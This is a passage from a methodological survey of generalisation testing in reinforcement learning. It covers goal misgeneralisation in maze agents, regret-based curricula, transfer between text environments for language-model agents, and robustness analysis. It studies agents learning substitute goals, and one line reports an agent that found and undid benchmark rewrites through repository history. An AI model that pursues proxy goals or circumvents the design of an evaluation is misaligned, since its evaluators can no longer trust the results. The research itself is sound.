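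A more practical check is to score the agent twice on distinguishing levels, once with the intended reward and once with a reward for reaching the substitute goal. The agent is not trained on the substitute reward.

| Intended reward, ordinary levels | Intended reward, distinguishing levels | Substitute reward, distinguishing levels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Usually low | The agent pursues the intended goal |
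| High | Low | High | Goal misgeneralisation |
| High | Low | Low | Lost skill, or a substitute goal that nobody has thought of |

### Two generators mixed in known proportions

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how the failure depends on the share of distinguishing levels in training. They built three tasks in which a mouse moves around a 13 × 13 grid with random walls. For each task they wrote two generators, one that produces levels in which both goals lead to the same or nearly the same behaviour and one that produces mostly distinguishing levels.

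| Task | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Seeds | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 8 | 200 million |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish in one cell | Cheese and dish placed independently | 3 | 200 million |
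| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 5 | 400 million |

Each training generator is a mixture that draws a distinguishing level with probability α and an ordinary level otherwise:

g_α = (1 − α) g_ordinary + α g_distinguishing

The team trained separate agents at nine values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. They tested every agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator, whatever α it was trained with. Each agent spent 512 steps on each level, which gave at least four episodes per level because an episode lasts at most 128 steps. The study compared five training methods, using eleven values of α and 16 seeds across the three tasks. That makes 880 agents, which fits the reported total of about 1,200 GPU hours.

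The generators do not guarantee solvable levels. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of distinguishing levels and 18% of ordinary ones. Even a perfect agent would therefore score below 1, so the scores of agents trained with α = 1 are a more realistic ceiling.

### The thresholds under random sampling

*Domain randomisation*, the simplest of the five methods, draws training levels at random from the mixture. The table shows which goal agents trained this way mainly pursued at three of the nine values of α.

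| Share of distinguishing levels in training | Cheese in the Corner | Keys and Chests | Cheese on a Dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Substitute | Substitute | Substitute |
| 1% | Substitute | Substitute | Intended |
| 10% | Intended | Intended | Intended |

The agents that did badly on distinguishing levels did well on ordinary ones and earned a high substitute reward, so they had the wrong goal, not just too little skill. In Keys and Chests, where a substitute reward is hard to define, the team counted the keys the mouse was carrying. Distinguishing levels have only three chests, so a mouse that carries more than three keys gains nothing from the extra ones.

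A shortage of distinguishing levels does not explain why agents in Cheese in the Corner still learned to head for the corner at α = 1%. If each of the 256 parallel simulations received a new level every 128 steps, an agent saw about 1.6 million levels during 200 million steps, and about 16,000 of them were distinguishing levels.

The thresholds are approximate. Successive values of α differ by a factor of about three, so a threshold reported as 10% could be anywhere from just above 3% to 10%. The figure for Cheese on a Dish also comes from only three seeds.

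The thresholds also depend on details unrelated to α. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent observes a stack of grids. The team used six grids to mark the dish and one to mark the cheese, so that the dish would be easier to learn. When they used a single grid for the dish as well, agents trained by random sampling were fairly robust even at small α. Longer training helped a little. At α = 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped going for the dish after the first 200 million steps. At lower values, even 1.5 billion steps of random sampling did not make agents as robust as most of the methods described below made them within 200 million.

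### Why training can tolerate the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this failure can occur when α is small. Let returns lie between 0 and 1. Training counts as successful if it finds a policy whose average return on the training levels is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. Let β be the share of distinguishing levels among those the agent will face in use, with β larger than α. Suppose that in every distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the substitute goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal.

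Theorem 1 then implies that if α ≤ ε, some policy counts as successful in training but, in use, pursues the substitute goal optimally and gets an intended return more than βC below the best possible.

The proof constructs such a policy and works out what it loses:

1. In each distinguishing level, let the policy pursue the substitute goal in a way that loses more than C of the intended return. In every other level, let it also pursue the substitute goal optimally. By the definition of those levels, this is optimal for the intended goal too.
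2. In training, the policy loses nothing on the share 1 − α of the levels. Let L be its average loss on the rest. Since returns lie between 0 and 1, L is at most 1. The average loss in training is therefore αL ≤ α ≤ ε, so the policy counts as successful.
3. In use, the policy loses more than C on a share β of the levels and nothing on the others. Its average loss is therefore more than βC.

For example, if α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, C = 0.6 and β = 1, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.6 in use.

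Step 2 also shows that the condition α ≤ ε is conservative. The policy counts as successful whenever αL ≤ ε, so if it loses only half the available return on distinguishing levels (L = 1/2), the risk extends to α = 2ε.

The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Many policies are near-optimal, and the one that training finds depends on what is easy to learn, as the dish experiment showed. The theorem therefore can't predict a threshold of 1% or 10%.

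Testing on held-out levels from the same mixture has much the same weakness as training on it. If α = 1%, an agent that solves every ordinary level but no distinguishing one succeeds on 99% of the mixture, a score that few experimenters would investigate. With a smaller α, a test may contain no distinguishing levels. Scoring the distinguishing levels separately, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, makes the failure obvious.

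### Selecting levels by regret

The other four training methods try to find distinguishing levels and use them more often. They rely on regret, the shortfall from the best achievable score, here calculated for each level instead of for a whole generator.

An agent that always walks to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is reachable but not in the corner. A program that collects high-regret levels will therefore collect levels that distinguish seeking the cheese from walking to the corner, without being given the substitute goal.

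Choosing the levels with the lowest return favours impossible ones, as selection by failure rate did in *No Regrets*. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected levels by lowest return in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable for most values of α, and the agents failed to learn even ordinary levels. An agent has zero regret on an impossible level, because no policy could do better there.

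The team collected levels in two ways. *Robust prioritised level replay* (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the mixture, estimates the agent's regret on them and stores those with the highest estimates. In other rounds it trains the agent on stored levels. *ACCEL* does the same but also edits copies of the levels it has just used for training, for example by adding or removing walls. It stores the edited copies with high estimated regret. In the main experiment, these edits could make more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

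The team combined each of these with two ways of estimating regret. The practical estimate takes the highest return that any version of the agent has earned on a level and subtracts the current average. The exact estimate replaces that highest return with the true maximum, which a program calculates from the map. In Keys and Chests, the program checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

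### The guarantee and its conditions

Theorem 2 describes an idealised form of this training, in which an adversary sees the policy and chooses the distribution over levels that gives it the highest average regret. The policy that keeps this highest regret as low as possible is called the *minimax regret* policy, and training produces a policy whose highest regret is within ε of that minimum. The trained policy's average return is then within ε of the best possible on every distribution over those levels. Unlike Theorem 1, this result requires no condition on α.

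The adversary could have chosen the distribution of levels that the agent meets in use, so the agent's regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret. A policy that sees the whole level can in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Training brought the worst-case regret within ε of zero, so the regret in use is at most ε.

Each step depends on an assumption:

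- The adversary can find the worst distribution over all levels, including levels that the training generator never produces. If it finds only a nearly worst one, the guarantee weakens in proportion.
- The agent sees the whole level. If it doesn't, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee acquires an extra term. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes a related problem, in which the adversary ends up choosing only levels where regret can't fall any further.
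- The reward is correct in distinguishing levels. A designer who never thought about such levels may have got the reward wrong there too.
- Training comes within ε of the best policy in the worst case, which is harder than doing so on average.

### Where regret helped and where it misled

Regret-based selection usually lowered the threshold. In Cheese in the Corner, all four combinations produced agents that pursued the cheese at α = 1%, where random sampling failed, and some still did so at lower values. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every positive α, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. PLR with the practical estimate was the least robust of the four overall.

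At α = 0, neither method had any distinguishing levels to store. In a further experiment, the team let ACCEL's edits create such levels, for instance by moving the cheese. These edits prevented the failure even at α = 0, but allowing them amounts to adding another source of levels to the training generator.

The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than random sampling. The distinguishing levels contain few chests, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high return in them by chance. The highest return on record is then well below the true maximum, which makes the estimate of regret too low. Suppose an agent could earn 2.5 on a level, now earns 1.5 and has never earned more than 1.6. Its regret is 1.0, but the practical estimate is 0.1, so ACCEL may discard a level the agent needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's level editing made this worse,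 because ACCEL also used the biased estimates to choose which edited copies to keep.

Exact regret is rarely available outside such small worlds. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that estimates of regret become noisy when rewards are rare, as they are in driving. It considers an alternative called *learnability*, which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses. If an agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. Learnability may be a poor way to find distinguishing levels. An agent that always walks to the corner almost never reaches cheese that lies off its path, so p and learnability are both close to zero even though regret is high. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, nobody had yet studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralisation.

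### What a single value of α would have shown

If the team had used only α = 1% in Cheese in the Corner, they would have reported that random sampling leads to goal misgeneralisation, whereas with only α = 10% they would have reported that it doesn't. Each report would have been correct for its generator, but adding more seeds or test levels would not have revealed that the result changes with α.

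The comparison between training methods also changes with α. In Cheese in the Corner, regret-based selection clearly beats random sampling at α = 1%. At 10% there is little room for improvement, and at 0 both methods fail unless edits can produce the missing levels. An average of the advantage over all tested values of α would depend mostly on how many values the experimenter chose on either side of the threshold, so it would not settle which method is better. It is more useful to report the advantage at each α and the range in which it appears.

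As with the share of walls opened in a maze, evenly spaced values would have missed most of the interesting range. A series from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points would have shown failure at 0 and success everywhere else, suggesting that any share of distinguishing levels above 0 is enough.

The sweep still varies only one setting, with grid size, wall density and the time limit held fixed. In a separate experiment, the team varied where the cheese could appear in the distinguishing training levels of Cheese in the Corner. They restricted it to a square next to the corner, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere. Random sampling did badly for every size of square, while regret-based selection still helped in some cases. This extends the finding to a second setting, but a full test would also vary the other settings.

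More importantly, the researchers already knew which substitute goal to look for. Regret-based training does not require this knowledge, but the researchers needed it to write both generators, define α and choose the test levels. Someone who had not thought of the corner would have had no reason to vary how often the cheese was there.

### When the substitute goal itself varies

Even when researchers know which goals an agent might learn, different agents may learn different ones. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of cases, which suggests that it had learned to pursue colour more than shape.

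In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated this experiment in a simpler maze with 100 agents that differed only in their training seed. Most of them also preferred the gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem. An agent receives its image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that each agent learned to detect the yellow line mainly through one of these two channels, and that which one was arbitrary.

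The generator's backgrounds also seem to have affected the results. With textured backgrounds, the agents treated red and green lines quite differently. When the team retrained agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for the two colours were much more alike. A researcher who had used only the textured mazes and the red line might have concluded that such agents generally prefer colour to shape.

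Some goals are so rare that they are unlikely to appear in a small experiment. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. In the study of the three mouse tasks, each setting had at most eight agents, one per seed. If such an agent occurs once in 512, the chance that a group of eight includes one is less than 2%.

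Testing many possible goals reduces reliance on a single guess. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They then had every agent choose between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. They used these choices to calculate a score for each object, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of pairs left out of the calculation. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between such objects.

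Shape influenced these agents more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found. The two experiments differ in their objects, images and training, so it's unclear which difference was responsible. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and that reversing the order of the stages could change the result. However, they trained only one agent for each of the 108 sequences. Given how much preferences varied between seeds in the experiment with coloured lines, some of the differences between individual sequences may be due to chance.

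## Language-model agents and machine-written environments

Most of the agents described so far started training with random weights, so they learned everything from their training levels. A language-model agent starts from a model already trained on a large share of the public internet. It acts by writing text, such as a search query or a command, and receives the outcome as text. Reinforcement learning then fine-tunes the model, adjusting its weights so that it collects more reward.

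Training runs are expensive, so few teams repeat them. Environments differ in interface as well as layout. One may list the allowed commands at every step, while another returns the same uninformative message after every mistake. The generator can itself be a language model that writes the rules, tools and scoring code, in which case its tendencies shape every level.

### Training on one environment and testing on four others

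Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion (3B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters, in five text environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA poses questions that need a search engine, TextCraft involves crafting items from *Minecraft*, ALFWorld consists of household chores, and BabyAI is set in a grid world. They trained each model on one environment at a time and tested it on all five, with eight attempts per task. The table shows the change in average score, in points out of 100, compared with the model before this training.

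| Trained on | 3B, same environment | 3B, other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| Mean | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 |

More than 90% of the average gain from training disappears when the agent is tested in a different environment. Changing the difficulty within one environment reduces the gain much less. For example, training the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

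The 7B model's average loss of 3.2 points after training on BabyAI comes from WebShop, where its score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Its scores on the other three environments rose by 1.8 points on average. Xi and colleagues attribute the fall to the agent coming to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI shows at every step. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score by 13 points, which this explanation doesn't predict.

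Each cell has only one reported training run, so the reversal could be due to model size or to luck. In further runs, the team trained 7B agents on one environment and then on a second. When BabyAI came second, after SearchQA, TextCraft or ALFWorld, the WebShop score fell by 2.7, 15.3 and 8.6 points respectively during the BabyAI stage. Training on BabyAI therefore seems to lower the 7B model's WebShop score, though the size of the drop varies. Removing the action list from BabyAI and retraining, with everything else unchanged, would test the explanation.

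Another agent trained on a random mixture of all five environments. It did about as well as agents that trained on the five in sequence, but the paper shows its scores only as lines in a plot. Like the combined navigation agent, it was tested only on environments it had trained on. The two-stage agents are better evidence about the effect of variety, because each left three environments unseen. Averaged over all twenty ordered pairs, their gain on unseen environments was 3.8 points, only slightly more than the 3.4 points gained after training on one environment.

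### Which training environments transfer

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, asked what makes a training environment good for transfer. Their four environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one environment at a time for 150 steps and tested it on the other three. They ran every experiment with three training seeds and averaged the last four checkpoints of each run.

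In the version of the experiment with all four environments, all twelve scores on environments other than the training environment fell. The table shows the changes in percentage points, next to two properties of each training environment.

| Trained on | Change on same environment | Mean change on other three | Characters per observation | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
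| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that transfer is better when observations contain more information and tasks need longer plans. Realism mattered less, since an abstract puzzle led to better transfer than simulated housework. Four environments are very few for a claim about two properties, and neither property alone ranks them correctly. The step count also partly measures difficulty, because a failed episode counts as the maximum of 50 steps. The team describes its evidence as indicative.

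Agents that improved less on their own environment may have changed less overall. To check this, the team trained agents longer on Sokoban and SciWorld, until the gains on those environments reached 68.4 and 41.8 points. Both environments still ranked ahead of WebShop and ALFWorld, but by a smaller margin.

The second experiment is stronger because it changes one setting of the training environment. Half of the training episodes had irrelevant text added to the observations, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, while the tasks, commands and rewards stayed the same. Total success on the other three environments rose by a relative 7.0% after training on ALFWorld, 33.4% after WebShop and 5.7% after Sokoban, or 1.2, 4.4 and 1.3 percentage points per environment. The added text made observations both longer and more varied, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. Adding the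 same sentence every time would separate the two.

Three of the four test environments were not strictly held out. The starting model could hardly solve any SciWorld task, so the team first trained it on example episodes from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. This warm-up changed what the agents later forgot. During training on Sokoban, WebShop success fell from 38.3% to 34.0% with the warm-up and from 34.4% to 15.0% without it. The effect was the opposite for Sokoban, which was not part of the warm-up. During training on WebShop, Sokoban success fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with the warm-up and stayed at about 12.5% without it. Scores on environments that the warm-up covered are therefore a poor guide to performance in new ones.

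Training on ALFWorld raised WebShop scores by about 6 points in Xi and colleagues' experiments but lowered them by 7.8 points in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The model Liu and colleagues used had already been trained on WebShop, so its score had further to fall, and the two models come from different developers. A matrix of transfer scores therefore depends on the starting model and training recipe as much as on the environments. Both teams used models from 2024, so the numbers may not hold for current agents.

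### Environments built from solved problems

WebShop and ALFWorld are single environments that people built by hand. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, generate whole families automatically:

1. A program draws the numbers for a mathematical problem, for example the prices, demand and storage limits of an inventory problem.
2. A solver computes the best achievable result, and the result of a simple default strategy.
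3. A language model receives the problem and a random passage from a collection of real documents. It writes a story around them, with a database, at least ten software tools and instructions for the agent.
4. Automatic checks reject environments that don't run. For most families, the program also replays the optimal solution to confirm that it earns the computed result.

In one environment, the agent orders parts for a hardware warehouse over six days. It sees demand forecasts that may be misleading and has to inspect a product to learn its true demand. A score of 0 means that the agent did no better than the default strategy of trusting the forecasts, and 1 means that it matched the optimum. The solver sets both ends of the scale before the language model writes anything, so the language model can't introduce a badly written scoring rule.

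The team fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, on 2,176 environments from three families. They tested it on 100 new environments from each of those families and each of eight families it had not trained on.

| Families | Relation to training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, routing, negotiation | Training families | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Knapsack, linear and quadratic programming | Unseen, similar structure | 0.14 | 0.77 |
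| Sequential stopping, sequential search | Unseen, different kind of decision | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Facility location, two kinds of scheduling | Unseen, limited number of inspections | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 0.204 to 0.815, is an average over five families, two of which the model trained on. Over the eight unseen families, the score rises from 0.30 to 0.65. That is still a large gain, and the transfer is much better than in the experiments with hand-built environments.

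This may be partly because the families have so much in common. The starting model already scored 0.96 on five of the problems when it received them in full as text, but only 0.23 when it had to act on them step by step, even with all the numbers revealed. Training therefore mostly taught it to operate in this kind of environment, where inspecting everything and then planning over the whole period works well. The trained agent does this in two of the three published examples. In the third, where every inspection has a cost, it stops after eight of 14 options, while the starting model inspects all 14 and scores 0. The gain is smaller in the families that limit inspections, which is consistent with this explanation.

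Other benchmarks provide a check on this because they don't share the generator's conventions. The average on ten tests of calling software functions rose from 61.3 to 64.1, and a travel-planning score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. In a simulated online business that runs for 365 days, the average final balance rose from 54,294 to 182,844. This is the largest relative gain, but eight of the paper's nine authors also helped write the business simulation, so it may share some of their assumptions. All these results come from a single training run.

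Shen and colleagues also trained the same starting model on 2,200 environments from EnvScaler, a rival generator that writes the environment first and the scoring rule afterwards. The learning algorithm and number of training steps were the same. This agent scored 58.6 on the function-calling tests, 0.75 on travel planning and 52,661 in the business simulation. The whole generator changed, including its tasks, tools and scoring, so the comparison can't show that the order of construction made the difference. There was also only one run for each generator, and the 5.5-point gap on function calling is about as large as the 5-point spread Verma measured between training seeds of a language model.

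### Rewritten repositories and pretraining

An environment left out of fine-tuning may still have appeared in the pretraining data. ALFWorld (2020) and WebShop (2022) have public code, and many public papers quote sample episodes from them. Scoring the model before fine-tuning, as all these teams did, shows what it can already do but not everything it has memorised. Fine-tuning may teach it to use memorised knowledge that it previously failed to apply, so contamination can inflate the measured gain as well as the final score.

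One response is to rewrite familiar environments. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this for 54 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a public code repository. They used 14 kinds of edit that leave the program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming variables, swapping the branches of a condition or adding code that never runs. They made 20 variants of each task, applying three randomly chosen kinds of edit to each variant. They kept the problem report and the tests for the fix the same, and did not train any agents.

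The team ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each variant. As with levels, a run on a new variant is more informative than a repeat on the same one. They tested four models, each with two *scaffolds* (the software that connects a model to its tools), on tasks from two benchmarks. Success was lower on the variants in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the drop was statistically significant in six. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. The models' ranking changed with the scaffold. On the same benchmark, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with one scaffold and 5.5 with the other, so robustness results need to specify the scaffold. On one of the benchmarks, solved tasks also cost between 4% and 23% more after rewriting, which success rates don't measure.

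These variants don't measure memorisation, because the problem and its solution haven't changed and a model that remembers the published fix can still apply it. A drop in performance is also ambiguous, since some edits add misleading code containing keywords from the problem report, which would slow down even an agent that had never seen the repository. One agent found the edits in the repository's history and undid them, so experimenters who rewrite environments should remove such traces.

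Goldie and colleagues try to prevent contamination by hiding the test. Their generator gives an agent the task of inventing a learning algorithm and builds the test part only after the agent has finished, with datasets the agent hasn't been told about. This stops the agent from tailoring its algorithm to the test. But many of these datasets are famous, and a model may have learned in pretraining which algorithms usually work on them.

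They also held out whole areas of machine learning while another model improved the agent's prompt over 30 rounds. On the held-out areas, a prompt tuned on 30 different tasks reached a rating of 1,024, compared with 983 for one tuned on the same task every time. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 41-point gap means the higher-rated prompt wins about 56% of comparisons. The confidence intervals overlap, but the rating rose with each increase in the number of tasks, from 1 to 5, 10 and 30. Tuning a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so testing for a benefit from variety this way takes comparatively little compute. The result doesn't show that fine-tuning would benefit in the same way.

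The safest test environment is one that has never been published and was written after the model's training data was collected. If the agent does much worse there than on a public environment of similar difficulty, contamination from the public one is a likely reason.

### When one model writes both training and test environments

Every language model repeats certain patterns in the environments it writes, such as how tools are named, where information is hidden and which mistakes are tolerated. If one model writes both the training and the test environments, an agent can learn those patterns and rely on them in test families that are new in every other respect. The eight unseen families of Shen and colleagues have this weakness because the same pipeline produced both them and the training families.

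The team compared two models as environment writers, but only on how often each succeeded. It asked each for 30 environments. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B delivered 22, of which 21 passed the checks, and the stronger Qwen3.7-Max delivered 30, all of which passed. A weaker model can therefore write environments that pass the checks. The team did not train separate agents on each model's environments, so the effect of the writer on the agent remains unknown.

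Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, replaced a different part of the process, the model that attempts the tasks. GPT-5 first wrote 555 machine-learning tasks, each with starter code and a scoring script, and attempted them many times. The team then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate GPT-5's better attempts. This is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, but the environments play the same role. In a second experiment, Qwen3-32B supplied the attempts on the same 555 tasks. The fine-tuned models' average score on MLGym, a benchmark of 13 research tasks, rose by 3.0% for the 8B model and 3.2% for the 14B model.

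This is weak evidence that the choice of teacher doesn't matter. Across the three test seeds, the 8B model's score changed by +0.171, −0.081 and +0.001, so one seed accounts for the whole gain. The new teacher also supplied only 2,100 usable examples, compared with about 17,000 from GPT-5, so its smaller effect could be due to the amount of data. Since GPT-5 still wrote all the tasks, the experiment doesn't test the effect of changing the task writer.

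The abilities of the model that writes the environments also limit what a family contains. Cai and colleagues dropped 359 of 914 candidate tasks because GPT-5 could not produce a working version. GPT-5 never beat the starter code on 195 of the remaining 555, so a filter that keeps only successful attempts removes those 195 tasks from the training data.

The team checked for overlap with the test tasks by comparing task descriptions. They found no shared sequence of eight words, and only six of the 555 tasks had a similarity score above 0.6, where identical texts score 1. However, the prompt used to generate new tasks with GPT-5 included CIFAR-10 and IMDb as example datasets, and both are in the test benchmarks. Tasks with different descriptions can use the same data, so counting the training tasks that use a test dataset would be a better check. The training tasks also follow MLGym's format,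 which may explain part of the gain on that benchmark.

### Repeated tests of one checkpoint

A fine-tuned language model gives different answers on different attempts, so researchers can easily get several scores from one training run and report their spread. That spread does not show how another training run would have scored. The eight attempts per task in Xi and colleagues and the five business simulations in Shen and colleagues are repeated evaluations of this kind.

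In a rare direct comparison, Cai and colleagues first tested one trained model of each size with three test seeds. They then trained the 8B and 14B models three times each and tested every resulting model with three test seeds.

| Model | Gain, one training run × three test seeds | Gain, three training runs × three test seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| 14B | 5.9% | 4.0% |

For the 8B model, repeating the training halved the gain, and even the smaller gain is uncertain. The score rose from 0.871 to 0.910, with a reported spread of 0.040. If that spread is the standard deviation across the three trained models, the 95% interval for their average extends about 0.10 to each side and includes the original 0.871. The nine results per model size are not independent, because each trained model produced three of them.

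### A design for four training runs

The next table lists what each experiment changed.

| Experiment | Changed | Held fixed | Training runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Whole training environment | Starting model, learning algorithm | One reported |
| Liu and colleagues, four environments | Whole training environment | Starting model, learning algorithm | Three |
| Liu and colleagues, added text | Irrelevant text in training observations | Tasks, commands, rewards | Three |
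| Shen and colleagues, unseen families | Mathematical problem and story in the test | Generating pipeline, scoring scale | One |
| Shen and colleagues, rival generator | Whole pipeline for training environments | Starting model, learning algorithm, training steps | One |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Form of the code in the test | Problem report, tests, agent | None |
| Cai and colleagues, training seeds | Training seed | Environments, teacher | Three |
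| Cai and colleagues, new teacher | Teacher and number of examples | Environments | One |
| Goldie and colleagues | Number of tasks used to tune the prompt | Model weights | None |

None of them changed only the writer of the environments and then retrained. A team that can afford four training runs could do this and test on held-out families at the same time:

1. Describe twelve families by their parameters and scoring rules, without any wording. Choose six at random for the final test and use them for nothing else.
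2. Give the same parameter draws to two language models from different developers, and let each write its own version of every environment.
3. Fine-tune two agents on the first writer's version of the six training families and two on the second writer's. Give each agent its own training seed and its own sample of environments.
4. Fix all settings in advance and use the last checkpoint of each run.
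5. Test the four agents and the starting model on both writers' versions of the six held-out families, with one attempt at each of 100 environments per family and writer.

The test takes 6,000 episodes. The training run of Shen and colleagues used about 35,000, so testing adds roughly a sixth of one run.

Let A→B be the average score of agents that trained on writer A's environments and took the test on writer B's. The advantage of a familiar writer is then

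[(A→A + B→B) − (A→B + B→A)]/2.

If one writer's environments are easier, the difference in difficulty cancels out. The gain from training is the agents' average score minus the starting model's. The fairest estimate uses only scores on the unfamiliar writer's environments.

Four runs can establish only large gains. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the 95% interval for the average of four agents is ±8 points. It widens to ±12 points with three agents and ±45 with two, so two runs are hardly better than one for this purpose. Testing on six families doesn't make up for the small number of agents.

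A team with only one training run should test the agent on as many held-out environment families as it can and report the result as applying only to that checkpoint. Repeating the experiment with a smaller model is useful practice but a poor substitute for more runs at the original size, because training on BabyAI raised WebShop scores at one model size and lowered them at the other.

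## What a passed test does not show

A test result may fail to hold where someone wants to use it, even if an agent scored well under every held-out generator, or one method beat another under all of them, with enough training runs to make luck an unlikely explanation. Experimenters can reduce some of the risks with further tests, but can only disclose others.

### The family is an assumption too

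A test across a family of generators still depends on somebody's choice of generators. It assumes that the world resembles something in the family rather than one particular generator, and a critic can question that assumption too. The meta-generalised methodology of Whiteson and colleagues draws the generator at random, but somebody has to choose what to draw it from. Adding another layer would move that choice up a level without removing it, and would multiply the work. Ten generators from each of ten families make a hundred generators, and testing a claim about a training method requires training new agents for each.

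A confidence interval based on random draws covers only the generators that the family's rule can produce, weighted as the rule weights them. A real warehouse is not a draw from that rule, so the interval leaves open whether the agent will generalise to it. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, illustrate the problem with a well-known model of segregation, in which simulated households move around a checkerboard if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even if a result holds however far the households can see, it carries over to a real city only if there is reason to think that one of the tested versions describes the city correctly.

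In practice the regress can end with a measurement or a decision. If an operator has measured the corridors of the forty buildings where a robot will drive, the experimenter no longer has to guess the range of widths. If a company promises that its robot can handle any corridor wider than 0.7 metres, that promise defines the target. Writing the family down also lets critics raise specific objections that the experimenter can test, such as that none of the maps has a ramp.

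### Generators written by one team

Eight generators from one team usually share code, simulated physics, an observation format and a reward. If all eight give the same result, the cause may be something they share. Suppose T teams each write K generators, and results vary between teams with variance σ_T² and between one team's generators with variance σ_G². Leaving training luck aside, the overall average has variance

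σ_T²/T + σ_G²/(TK).

In an invented example, the standard deviation is 10 points between teams and 12 between generators from the same team. Testing on eight generators from one team then gives a standard error of 10.9 points, while testing on two from each of four teams gives 6.6. The single team would calculate only 4.2 from the scatter of its own results, because those results contain no information about how much teams differ.

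Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem for decades under the name *robustness analysis*, which means checking whether different models of one phenomenon give the same result. Levins (1966) recommended it in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* for fields where every model is a simplification. He argued that if models with different simplifications agree, the result probably doesn't depend on the simplifications.

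Levins also described a case where agreement between models was misleading. In the standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, x is the size of the population, r its growth rate and K the number the environment can support. One can derive from it that fast-growing species have smaller average populations, and a model with many predators and prey gives the same result. But in both models, a high r also makes the population crash faster when it is too large, an effect nobody had intended r to have. Adding a constant predation rate p can reverse the result. With K fixed, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which is larger for larger r.

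Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, rejected the idea that agreement among models is evidence. According to Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, they argued that a result shared by all the models must be true if we know that at least one of the models is true, but that their agreement is no evidence if we know that all are false or don't know whether any is true. Simulated buildings are models we know to be false, since no generator reproduces a real building exactly.

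Weisberg accepts the argument for arbitrary sets of models, but replies that modellers do more than count agreements. His example is a simple model of prey (V) and predators (P):

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

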